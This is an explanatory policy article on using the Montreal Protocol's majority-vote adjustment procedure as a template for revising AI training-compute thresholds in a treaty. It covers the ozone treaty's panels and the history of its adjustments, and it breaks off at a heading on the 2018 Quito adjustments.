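# Revising AI compute thresholds by majority vote: the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure as a template

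## The Montreal Protocol and AI compute thresholds

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a treaty under which 197 states and the European Union limit, and in most cases end, the production and consumption of chemicals that break down ozone in the stratosphere. Its parties have been revising those limits since 1990. An AI compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty or ban applies. Both the Protocol's limits and compute thresholds are numbers set in law that depend on changing technical knowledge. No treaty limiting AI compute is in force, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several, and anyone drafting one has to decide how its numbers would change after signature.

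### What the Protocol controls

Manufacturers used ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans, foams, solvents and fire extinguishers. The Montreal Protocol mostly limits how much of these chemicals each party produces and consumes in a year, rather than how much it emits. Article 1 defines production as the amount made, minus what approved technologies destroy and what goes entirely into making other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so a country with no chemical industry still has to limit its consumption.

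A chemical becomes a "controlled substance" when it appears in one of the treaty's annexes. Annex A lists the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the halons, which are bromine-containing gases for fighting fires. Annex B adds other CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Annex C holds the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as a stopgap replacement for CFCs, along with some brominated relatives. Annex E has a single entry, methyl bromide. Annex F lists the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do no harm to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases; an amendment of 2016 brought them in. (Annex D is the odd one out, a list of products that contain Annex A chemicals.)

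The limits, called control measures, are in Articles 2A to 2J, roughly one article for each chemical family. Each article sets a baseline and a series of dates. In the current text, a developed country had to hold its CFC consumption to the 1986 level from July 1989, cut it to 25 per cent of that level from 1994 and reach zero from 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential. The HFC schedule for most developed countries starts at 90 per cent of a baseline in 2019 and falls to 15 per cent from 2036.

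Chemicals differ greatly in the damage they do per tonne, so the Protocol gives each substance an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), a weight relative to CFC-11. A party multiplies its tonnage of each substance by the weight and adds up the results within each group. The UN Environment Programme's text of *Annex A* gives CFC-11 a weight of 1.0, CFC-115 a weight of 0.6 and halon-1301 a weight of 10. For example, a country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of CFC-115 would have a calculated level of 160, which is the figure the limit applies to. Changing a weight can therefore make the limit easier or harder for a country to meet, even if the limit itself stays the same. According to a note under the annex, the weights are "estimates based on existing knowledge" and will be revised periodically.

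For HFCs, the parties weight each gas by global warming potential (GWP) instead of ozone-depleting potential (ODP). GWP converts a tonne of gas into the equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide. The choice of weight greatly affects how harmful a gas appears. UNEP's *Annex C* gives the common refrigerant HCFC-22 a low ODP of 0.055 but a high GWP of 1,810.

### Two groups of parties

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol sets separate terms for developing countries. A developing country qualified if its consumption of Annex A chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined, or at any time before 1999. These countries may delay compliance with the earlier control measures by ten years, and they measure their cuts from a later baseline. For CFCs, that baseline is average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. Under Article 5, their capacity to comply also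 depends on money and technology from the richer parties, which pay into a Multilateral Fund.

By one count, developing countries make up 147 of the Protocol's 196 parties, which gives them about three-quarters of the votes. The companies that first made CFCs in bulk were mostly in developed countries. Any voting rule for the Protocol has to deal with that imbalance.

### Why changing a treaty normally takes ratification

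A state takes on a treaty obligation by consenting to it. Ratification is the formal act of consent, and it usually follows a domestic procedure such as a vote in parliament. An amendment changes what the state agreed to, so under the general law of treaties it does not bind an existing party that has not joined it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

The ozone treaties follow the default for amendments, under rules set out in the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), the Protocol's framework treaty. The secretariat circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try for consensus and, if that fails, can adopt an amendment to the Protocol by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The vote settles only the text, which governments then ratify individually. Unless the Protocol provides otherwise, the amendment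 enters into force ninety days after two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, and it binds only those that have. For each later ratifier, it takes effect ninety days after that party deposits its ratification.

So parties to one treaty can be bound by different versions of it for years. The Beijing Amendment dates from the end of 1999. According to UNEP's *Decision IX/1*, 171 parties had ratified it by 1 November 2011, while 196 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990. After almost twelve years, at least 25 parties had still not ratified the Beijing Amendment, even though practically every state had joined the treaty.

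The Vienna Convention has a simpler procedure for annexes, which are limited to scientific, technical and administrative matters. Once the parties adopt an annex, it takes effect after six months without ratification, except for states that object in writing. An annex that involves amending the treaty cannot take effect until the amendment does.

### Training compute and FLOP

Developers train an AI model by using arithmetic to adjust its internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people usually write them as powers of ten, which can make very different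 figures look close. For example, 10^27 is a thousand times 10^24.

FLOP is also easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast hardware runs. A data centre that sustained 10^19 FLOP per second would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little under twelve days and take more than three years to reach 10^27. Some treaty proposals limit both total FLOP and FLOP per second, because a cap on speed lengthens the time needed to reach a forbidden total.

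Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most of them start from training compute, although the underlying concern is what a model can do. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity known as scaling laws, so a threshold can serve as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look. Compute also comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to monitor than, say, the quality of training data. Developers also know the compute figure early, whereas they can't test capabilities until there is a model. According to a recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance.

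The proxy is imperfect. Scaling laws are patterns in past data, and Scholefield and colleagues report that critics doubt their value as a guide to risk. People also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also later fine-tuning and even the compute a model uses when it answers questions. A threshold therefore needs a counting rule that specifies which operations count and how much weight they carry. For example, under the EU's July 2025 guidelines, when a developer derives a small model from a large one, the large model's training compute counts too, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Without that rule, a developer could distil a powerful model into a compact one and report only the small amount of compute used in the last step.

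The Montreal Protocol caps a country's total production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances each year, whereas a compute threshold normally applies to a single model. A country could therefore train a hundred models just under the threshold without breaking any rule.

### Reporting, licensing and bans

The effect of a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, depends on what rule applies above it. Developers must inform an authority above a reporting threshold but may continue, need permission above a licensing threshold, and may not train the model at all above a ban threshold. A reporting threshold set too low mostly creates paperwork, whereas a ban threshold set too low stops work that was probably harmless. States would presumably want much more control over a ban threshold than over a reporting threshold.

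The EU AI Act belongs near the reporting end. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, still has that figure. The provider has to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks and takes on further duties, but it needs no licence to train. It can contest the classification, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't settle how a model is classified. The usual figure in American measures was ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which his successor revoked, required reports above 10^26 FLOP, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have used the same threshold.

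The treaty proposals go much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds four that set numbers, all from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table compares their figures, as Koopmanschap and Barten report them, with the EU's.

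| Instrument | Status | Reporting or monitoring above | Licence above | Ban above | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 FLOP | – | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP; monitoring above the speed of 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | – | – | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | – | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
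| Aguirre | Proposal | – | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The developer of a model just above the EU's line must currently notify the AI Office. Two of these proposals would require a licence for that model, and the other two would ban it. Earlier proposals tended to start lower still. Scholefield and colleagues list starting points for regulation from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) up to 10^25 (PauseAI, a campaign group). Miotti co-wrote both the 10^21 proposal, in 2023, and *A Narrow Path*, where licensing begins ten thousand times higher. The two schemes differ in design, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how opinion has changed, but it does suggest that nobody has a settled view of the right number.

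Inspectors also have to be able to enforce a treaty threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of hidden facilities in H100s, the Nvidia AI chip in the table. An unconcealed site with about 10,000 H100s' worth of chips draws some 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can pick out. Below that size, detection gets much harder, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, enforcing a low threshold relies heavily on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because nobody will spot the smaller sites from above.

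### A number that ages

Any threshold the negotiators choose will go out of date. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same dangers. A regulator who only wants to identify the most advanced models may instead need to raise it as training runs grow. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that identifying the most advanced models is the aim of the 10^25 threshold, which then cost tens of millions of euros to reach. Scholefield and colleagues record proposals for revising thresholds that range from once a year, at a meeting in Geneva (Miotti and Wasil), to "every couple of months" (Heim and Koessler). Inside the EU this is manageable, because the AI Act empowers the Commission to change the figure by delegated act, a form of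 secondary legislation. A treaty has no equivalent of the Commission, and if the number is in the treaty text and the ordinary rule applies, each correction needs its own round of ratifications. That may take years, and the next correction could be due before the last one binds every party.

One answer to this problem is Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, which lets the parties adjust agreed limits and weights by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails (UNEP, *Article 2*). These adjustments need no ratification and bind every party, including those that voted no.

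## The adjustment procedure, from assessment to binding rule

A delegation that wants to change a limit under the Montreal Protocol follows the four clauses of Article 2(9), (a) to (d), in order. It needs an expert assessment to build on, a proposal that reaches the other parties six months before they meet, and then their agreement or, failing that, a vote. The change normally takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies the parties. The process usually takes a little over a year from proposal to binding rule. The assessment must exist before the proposal is made, and it is probably the hardest step to reproduce for compute.

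### Clause (a): what the parties may decide

Clause (a), in the text UNEP publishes, covers changes to weights and limits. The parties may revise the ozone-depleting potentials in Annexes A, B, C and E, and the global warming potentials of the main CFCs, the HCFCs and the HFCs. They may also change the limits on production and consumption, including the "scope, amount and timing" of any cut. Under paragraph 10 of the same article, adding a new chemical requires the slower amendment procedure.

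Any such decision must be "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". Clause (a) uses "may", so an assessment never obliges the parties to change anything.

### Article 6 and the three panels

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* page, the parties have had to assess the control measures at least every four years since 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, who report within a year of being convened. Formally, the parties make the assessment and the experts supply the material for it, although most people call the experts' reports the assessments.

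Assessments must take place at least every four years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004) dates the first report to 1989 and the next major ones to 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002. There were four panels at first, but the parties merged the technology and economics panels in 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, which contains the original instructions for the scientific panel, called for chapters of 50–100 pages, each with a five-page summary, and a ten-page summary of the whole report for policymakers.

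The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, a guide for new delegates, describes the three panels that remain:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel tracks the state of the ozone layer and the related atmospheric science. It draws on hundreds of scientists around the world.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ozone loss does to human health and the environment. Most of its members work in photobiology and photochemistry.
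- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers what industry makes and uses, what could replace it, and the economics of switching. It also reports every year and answers specific questions from the parties.

A delegation arguing for an earlier phase-out will probably need TEAP most, because other governments will want to know whether substitutes exist and what they cost. The parties have set detailed rules for this panel. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2012), TEAP has about 18 to 22 members, about half of whom should come from developing countries. Governments nominate them, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. Five technical committees work under the panel, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. Earth Negotiations Bulletin,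 which reports on UN environmental talks, counted 19 panel members and over 150 volunteer experts in July 2026 in its *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026).

Members can't be current representatives of a government to the Protocol, and they take no instructions from whoever nominated them. They may have ties to industry. Under the terms of reference, members are expected to have a mix of affiliations, and a strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict of interest. Members disclose their jobs, shares, patents and consulting work every year, and three-quarters of the panel can exclude a colleague from a topic. A member may withhold details for national security or commercial confidentiality, but must then stay out of all discussions on related subjects.

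TEAP can make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, but it may not recommend policy or judge a country's plans. It issues its reports by consensus and records minority views. These rules lead to some careful phrasing. In 2026, for example, its chemicals committee examined Steam Plasma Arc, a technology for destroying controlled substances, and concluded that parties might wish to consider approving it. Canada then wrote the draft decision.

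### What "based on the assessments" requires in practice

Methyl bromide, a fumigant, is a simple example. Annex E originally listed its ozone-depleting potential as 0.7. The Scientific Assessment Panel's 1994 report put the figure at about 0.6, and in 1995 the parties substituted "0.6" for "0.7", as the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. The panel's 1998 report lowered the estimate to 0.4, but the parties did not change the treaty's figure, which is still 0.6.

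That number had little practical effect, because methyl bromide is the only substance in its annex and its limits are percentages of a baseline. A new weight changes the baseline and the annual total by the same factor, so a country's permitted tonnage stays the same. The episode is therefore better evidence of how the formal link works than of how governments behave when an assessment would leave them worse off.

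The parties also decline to act when more is at stake. Developing countries have to phase out HCFCs by 2030, but may then use an average of 2.5 per cent of their baseline each year until 2040 to service existing cooling equipment. In July 2025 delegates considered this allowance, agreed to keep it and concluded that they needed no formal decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The parties have the same freedom over funding, which follows a separate procedure. TEAP first estimated that developing countries would need $1.282–1.755 billion for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the parties settled on $695 million, little more than half the low end of that estimate.

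The assessment is a fairly loose precondition. Article 2(9) makes no one responsible for checking that a proposal follows from the evidence, and it sets no age limit on assessments. This has been tolerable for chemicals, but a state that opposed a lower compute threshold could argue that the latest assessment predated the newest models and that no lawful vote was possible. A compute clause could prevent this by referring to "the most recent published assessment" and allowing the parties to proceed if the panel is late.

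### Clause (b): the proposal and the notice period

The secretariat has to send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Clause (b) doesn't restrict who may propose one. In practice, governments make the proposals, since TEAP has to stay out of policy.

The notice period determines the timetable for the negotiating year. The 2026 Meeting of the Parties was due to open in Kigali on 2 November, so a proposal for that meeting had to go out by 2 May. The Open-ended Working Group, where the parties prepare their decisions, met in Bangkok from 13 to 17 July. Delegates therefore have at least two months to read a proposal and consult their ministries before the Working Group meets, and more than three months afterwards to find a compromise.

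The Working Group is open to every party and has two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. Panel members present their findings and take questions. A government that wants a decision circulates a draft, known as a conference room paper. If others disagree with it, the co-chairs usually send it to a contact group, a smaller session where delegates go through the text and put disputed words in square brackets. The Working Group then forwards the text to the Meeting of the Parties, which can adopt it. The same co-chairs run a three-day preparatory segment there to finish the negotiation, and the parties then make the decision in a high-level segment. In July 2026, for example, the Working Group forwarded Canada's draft on Steam Plasma Arc after American delegates questioned Canada about the destruction rate and Iran asked for a reporting form.

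Governments can also fight over whether to have an assessment at all. At the same meeting, Lesotho proposed asking the panels to assess nitrous oxide, which damages ozone but is not a controlled substance. It briefly presented its draft, then withdrew it for further consultation among African states. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and several others then opposed taking up the subject, arguing that countries already had enough to do. Controlling nitrous oxide would take an amendment, which must also rest on an assessment, so states can prevent one by blocking the study. Article 6 removes this risk for chemicals already under control, because their assessment takes place every four years whether or not anyone requests it. A compute treaty needs the same automatic review so that the states with the most to lose from a new threshold cannot quietly block it this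 way.

Clause (b) also sets no limit on how far the final text may depart from the one the secretariat circulated. Delegates need some room to bargain. But if they changed a proposal to lower a threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and adopted 10^24 on the last night of talks, the six months' notice would have been of little use to a government whose developers were training models with between 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. One fix would be to require the adopted threshold to lie between the current one and the circulated proposal furthest from it.

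### Clauses (c) and (d): agreement, notice and entry into force

Under clause (c) the parties must "make every effort" to reach consensus. They may vote only when they have exhausted those efforts, and the proposal then needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. They seem never to have held such a vote. When a dispute over a committee seat looked as if it might end in a vote in July 2026, the Protocol's Executive Secretary, Megumi Seki, said it would be the first under the Protocol and hoped to avoid it. The parties filled the seat by acclamation.

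Clause (d) makes the decision binding on all parties and requires the depositary to communicate it to them "forthwith". Unless the decision provides otherwise, it enters into force six months after the depositary circulates that communication, so any delay in circulating it also delays the rule.

The date an adjustment enters into force is also separate from the date its new limit applies. An adjustment in force from June 2027 could set a limit that starts in 2030, giving industry time to prepare. The parties could also use the words "unless otherwise provided" to make a decision take effect in less than six months.

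### What a compute panel would have to measure

The closest equivalent to an ozone-depleting potential is the capability a developer can reach with a given amount of training compute. To estimate it, a panel could fix a set of tests, for example on breaking into computer networks, and find the smallest training run that produced a model able to pass them. Repeating this each year would show how fast algorithmic progress was reducing the compute needed, and so making the threshold less effective. An annual report is realistic, since the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) already produces one.

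The estimate would be much shakier than its chemical counterpart because a molecule's properties are fixed, while a model's capabilities can rise after training, when someone fine-tunes it, connects it to software tools or lets it use more compute on each answer. A panel that relied on known training runs would also tend to set the figure too high. The smallest run known to have reached a capability gives only an upper limit on the compute required, since developers may not have tried with less. A threshold based on that figure would let dangerous models through.

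The panel would also have to count the models and developers in each country that each possible threshold would cover. Governments would want these counts before agreeing to anything, much as they want to know who makes a chemical. But a reporting threshold produces no data about models below it, so a panel considering a cut from the EU's 10^25 FLOP to 10^24 would have no notifications for the models affected. A treaty whose threshold may have to fall therefore needs monitoring below that threshold, as in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, where monitoring starts at a hundredth of the ban threshold.

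The panel would also have to assess whether inspectors could verify the new threshold. If each H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, roughly 40 per cent of its peak, ten thousand of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A site that large would give satellites a good chance of spotting it. The hundred chips that fit in a shipping container would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about 290 days to reach 10^24. A tenfold cut in the threshold can therefore make a hidden container a serious concern rather than a minor one. For each candidate threshold, the panel would have to estimate the smallest site that could cross it within, say, a year, and how likely inspectors would be to find that site.

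The ozone panels can sample the air, an advantage no compute panel would have. HFC-23 is a strong greenhouse gas that comes largely from making HCFC-22. In 2025 the scientific panel compared emissions inferred from the atmosphere with TEAP's total from reported and estimated sources. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported a gap of between 9.6 and 13.3 kilotonnes, which the panels couldn't explain. This is weak enforcement, but it does show that some emissions are unaccounted for. An undeclared training run leaves no such trace. The closest substitutes are chip sales and electricity use, which are better evidence of how much computing a site could do than of what it did.

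### Which existing bodies could do the work

The *International AI Safety Report* is the obvious place to start. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with advice from experts nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations. Like TEAP, it makes no policy recommendations. It could supply much of the background on capability, but it has no treaty mandate, and developers don't have to provide figures for it.

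The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, which gives the panel a stronger claim to represent the world's governments. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's remit covers the opportunities and effects of AI as well as the risks, but excludes military matters. That exclusion would be awkward for a panel advising on verification, because a state could carry out a forbidden training run in a military data centre.

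Both bodies mostly synthesise existing research, and developers often don't publish the training compute of their leading models. Outside groups such as the research organisation Epoch AI estimate it from public information. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three is good enough to follow a trend over several years, but it can't show whether a particular model is above or below 10^25 FLOP, and it gives only a rough count of models close to that threshold.

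Some public authorities do see confidential material. The EU's AI Office receives notifications from providers, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. Neither body answers to the parties of a global treaty, and both would have good reasons not to share company secrets with a panel that included members nominated by rival states.

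The ozone treaty partly avoids this problem because parties report national totals to the secretariat. Such totals would protect AI developers less well, because if a country has only two companies training models above 10^26 FLOP, each can subtract its own number from the total to find the other's. A small technical staff, bound to secrecy, could collect the individual figures from national authorities and give the panel only ranges or worldwide counts. Some states would still not trust that staff with the figures.

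The compute panel would also need money. The ozone system relies on volunteers, and the Protocol's trust fund has a budget of only about $5.9 million for 2026. Volunteers can review published studies in their spare time, but independent tests of the largest models require paid engineers and a lot of hardware.

TEAP's disclosure rules could also cause problems for a compute panel. Many of the people who know how much compute a capability takes work for a handful of companies, under confidentiality agreements. An expert who couldn't disclose relevant interests would have to sit out the discussions where that knowledge mattered most. The rules do let the panel question a member it has excluded from a topic, and a compute panel could use the same arrangement to hear from developers' staff without giving them a say in the findings.

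## How adjustments brought phase-outs forward, 1990 to 2018

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments adopted at seven meetings of the parties, from London in 1990 to Quito in 2018. The parties can next adopt adjustments in Kigali in November 2026. The first six rounds mostly brought deadlines forward or set deadlines where there had been none. The Quito adjustments permitted some extra uses of HCFCs, so they are a useful test of whether an adjustment can loosen a limit.

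### The seven rounds

The percentages in the table are shares of a baseline, usually a country's own consumption in an earlier year. Limits start on 1 January unless the table gives a month. "Developing countries" means the Article 5 parties.

| Meeting | Substance and parties | Old limit | New limit | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | CFCs, developed | 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 |
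| London | Halons, developed | 1986 level from 1992 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 |
| Copenhagen | CFCs, developed | Zero from 2000 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 |
| Copenhagen | Halons, developed | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1994 | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 |
| Copenhagen | Other CFCs and two solvents (Annex B), developed | Zero from 2000 (methyl chloroform 2005) | Zero from 1996 | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 |
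| Vienna | CFCs and halons, developing | Ten-year delay, subject to review | Ten years after the London dates, so zero from 2010 | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 |
| Vienna | HCFCs, developed | Cap of 3.1% of 1989 CFC use plus 1989 HCFC use | 3.1% becomes 2.8% | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 |
| Vienna | HCFCs, developing | No dates | 2015 level from 2016, zero from 2040 | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 |
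| Vienna | Methyl bromide, developed | 1991 level from 1995 | 75% from 2001, 50% from 2005, zero from 2010 | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 (Annex E change: 1 January 1997) |
| Vienna | Methyl bromide, developing | No dates | 1995–1998 average from 2002 | 7 December 1995 | As above |
| Montreal | Methyl bromide, developed | Zero from 2010 | 75% from 1999, 50% from 2001, 30% from 2003, zero from 2005 | 17 September 1997 | Six months after the depositary's notice |
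| Montreal | Methyl bromide, developing | 1995–1998 average from 2002 | Also 80% from 2005, zero from 2015 | 17 September 1997 | Six months after the depositary's notice |
| Beijing | CFCs and halons that developed countries make for developing ones | Up to 15% of 1986 production, no end date | Falls in steps to zero from 2010 | 3 December 1999 | Six months after the depositary's notice |
| Beijing | Methyl bromide made for developing countries | Up to 15% of 1991 production, no end date | Falls in steps to zero from 2015 | 3 December 1999 | Six months after the depositary's notice |
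| Montreal | HCFCs, developed | 35% from 2010, 10% from 2015, 0.5% from 2020, zero from 2030 | 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, zero from 2020 plus 0.5% for servicing until 2030 | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 |
| Montreal | HCFCs, developing | 2015 level from 2016, zero from 2040 | 2009–2010 average from 2013, 90% from 2015, 65% from 2020, 32.5% from 2025, zero from 2030 plus an average of 2.5% for servicing until 2040 | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 |
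| Quito | HCFCs, both groups | Final allowances only for servicing cooling equipment | Same allowances, more permitted uses, and a clause for essential uses | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 |

The Beijing adjustments closed a gap in the earlier phase-outs. After 1996, factories in developed countries could still make CFCs for developing countries' "basic domestic needs", and the treaty set no end date. According to the text in the International Environmental Agreements Database, the adjustments first tied the allowance to each country's average production for that purpose in 1995–1997, then cut it to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010, the year developing countries' own CFC phase-out was due.

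In the five rounds with exact dates, adjustments entered into force 224 to 301 days after adoption. Six months of that was the standard waiting period, and the rest was the time the depositary took to circulate the decision. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) is dated 5 February 1996, 60 days after adoption in Vienna. Circulation took 42 days after Quito. For London, Copenhagen and Montreal 2007, counting back six months from entry into force gives about 70, 117 and 54 days. A compute treaty could set a deadline of perhaps two weeks for the notice, which would save a month or more without shortening anyone's time to prepare.

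### London, 1990: from a cut to a phase-out

In 1987 the parties agreed to halve CFC consumption in developed countries by 1998 and to hold halons at their 1986 level. In London in 1990, they brought the CFC halving forward to 1995 and agreed to end consumption of both in 2000, except for essential uses of halons with no adequate alternative. The American Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the text.

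The parties adopted these limits on 29 June 1990, and the limits became binding 251 days later, on 7 March 1991. The London Amendment, which the parties adopted at the same meeting for new chemicals, entered into force only in August 1992.

The London text also scheduled a review of the CFC limits for 1992, "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". This didn't commit the parties to a particular cut, but it meant nobody had to persuade the others to reopen a two-year-old deal. A compute treaty could do the same by having each decision on a threshold set the date of the next review.

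### Copenhagen, 1992: four years earlier again

The review led to much faster cuts. Developed countries had to cut CFCs to 25 per cent of the 1986 level by 1 January 1994 and phase them out by 1 January 1996 (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). The halon phase-out moved from 2000 to 1 January 1994.

Halon producers therefore had a little over thirteen months between the decision and the end of their market, apart from exempted uses and supplies to developing countries. The new rule was binding for only the last 101 days of that period.

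Of the seven rounds, the adjustment procedure made the clearest difference at Copenhagen. The London Amendment took 773 days to enter into force. If the Copenhagen limits on CFCs and halons had taken as long, they would have become law in early January 1995, a year after the first of them was due to apply. The London and Copenhagen Amendments each needed only twenty ratifications to enter into force, but they bound only the parties that ratified them, whereas the CFC and halon adjustments bound every party to the Protocol.

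When the parties moved the CFC phase-out to 1996 at Copenhagen, they also added a clause allowing production and consumption for uses they agreed were essential. The London text had such an exemption for halons but not for CFCs. The new clause probably made the earlier date easier to accept, since a government worried about a particular medical or military use could seek an exemption for it. It also meant that the actual limit would depend partly on later decisions about which uses were essential.

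### Montreal, 2007: the replacements and the price of dropping them

By the mid-2000s, developing countries were making more and more HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs. IISD (2008) linked this growth to a perverse incentive under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, so a factory could earn more of these payments by making more HCFC-22.

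The existing limits did little to restrain this. Developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2016 at whatever level they reached in 2015, and did not have to cut it until 2040. A country that expanded its use before 2015 would get a larger allowance for the following 25 years.

The 2007 adjustment replaced that baseline with the average of 2009 and 2010 and moved the freeze to 2013. It added cuts of 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025, and brought the phase-out forward to 2030. The parties chose baseline years that were still in the future, so some incentive to expand first remained, but for three years rather than eight. Negotiators setting a national compute allowance would face the same problem, and could avoid it by choosing a baseline year that has already ended.

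Developed countries' consumption limits changed little. The 2010 limit fell from 35 to 25 per cent of the baseline, and the 2015 limit stayed at 10 per cent. Consumption had to reach zero in 2020, with 0.5 per cent allowed for servicing until 2030, almost as under the old schedule. The more important change for these countries was that the same percentages now applied to production, which the treaty had previously only frozen.

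Most of the new burden therefore fell on developing countries, and the richer parties agreed to pay for it. The parties had set up the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990 to cover developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the Protocol. Contributions for 1993 were $113.34 million, and donors refill the Fund every three years. Its Executive Committee has seven members from each group, so neither group can outvote the other on how to spend the money.

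In *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed that future funding would be "stable and sufficient" to meet all agreed incremental costs of the faster schedule. They also told the Executive Committee to change its rules on factories built after 1995 and on "second conversions". The Fund had normally refused to pay for newer factories, or to pay twice for the same one. But a company that had used the Fund's money to switch from CFCs to HCFCs would now have to switch again because of a decision it could not have foreseen.

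The phase-out dates are in the adjustment and legally bind every party, but the promise of money is only in the accompanying decision, without a set amount. Donors and recipients therefore negotiate the amount again every three years. In an October 2026 article in The New Indian Express, Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), which campaigns for stronger ozone and climate rules, were still urging governments to agree a replenishment for 2027–2029 that would let developing countries meet their obligations. A developing country entering a similar bargain would be safer if its next deadline depended on the money arriving.

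Several developing countries backed the proposal. Micronesia was among the first to campaign for it, and Argentina and Brazil joined the EU and the United States in supporting it. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026) describes how Romina Picolotti, then Argentina's environment minister, helped get it passed. The parties reached consensus in September 2007, and the adjustment entered into force on 14 May 2008, well before the first new limit applied.

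### Quito, 2018: can an adjustment loosen a limit?

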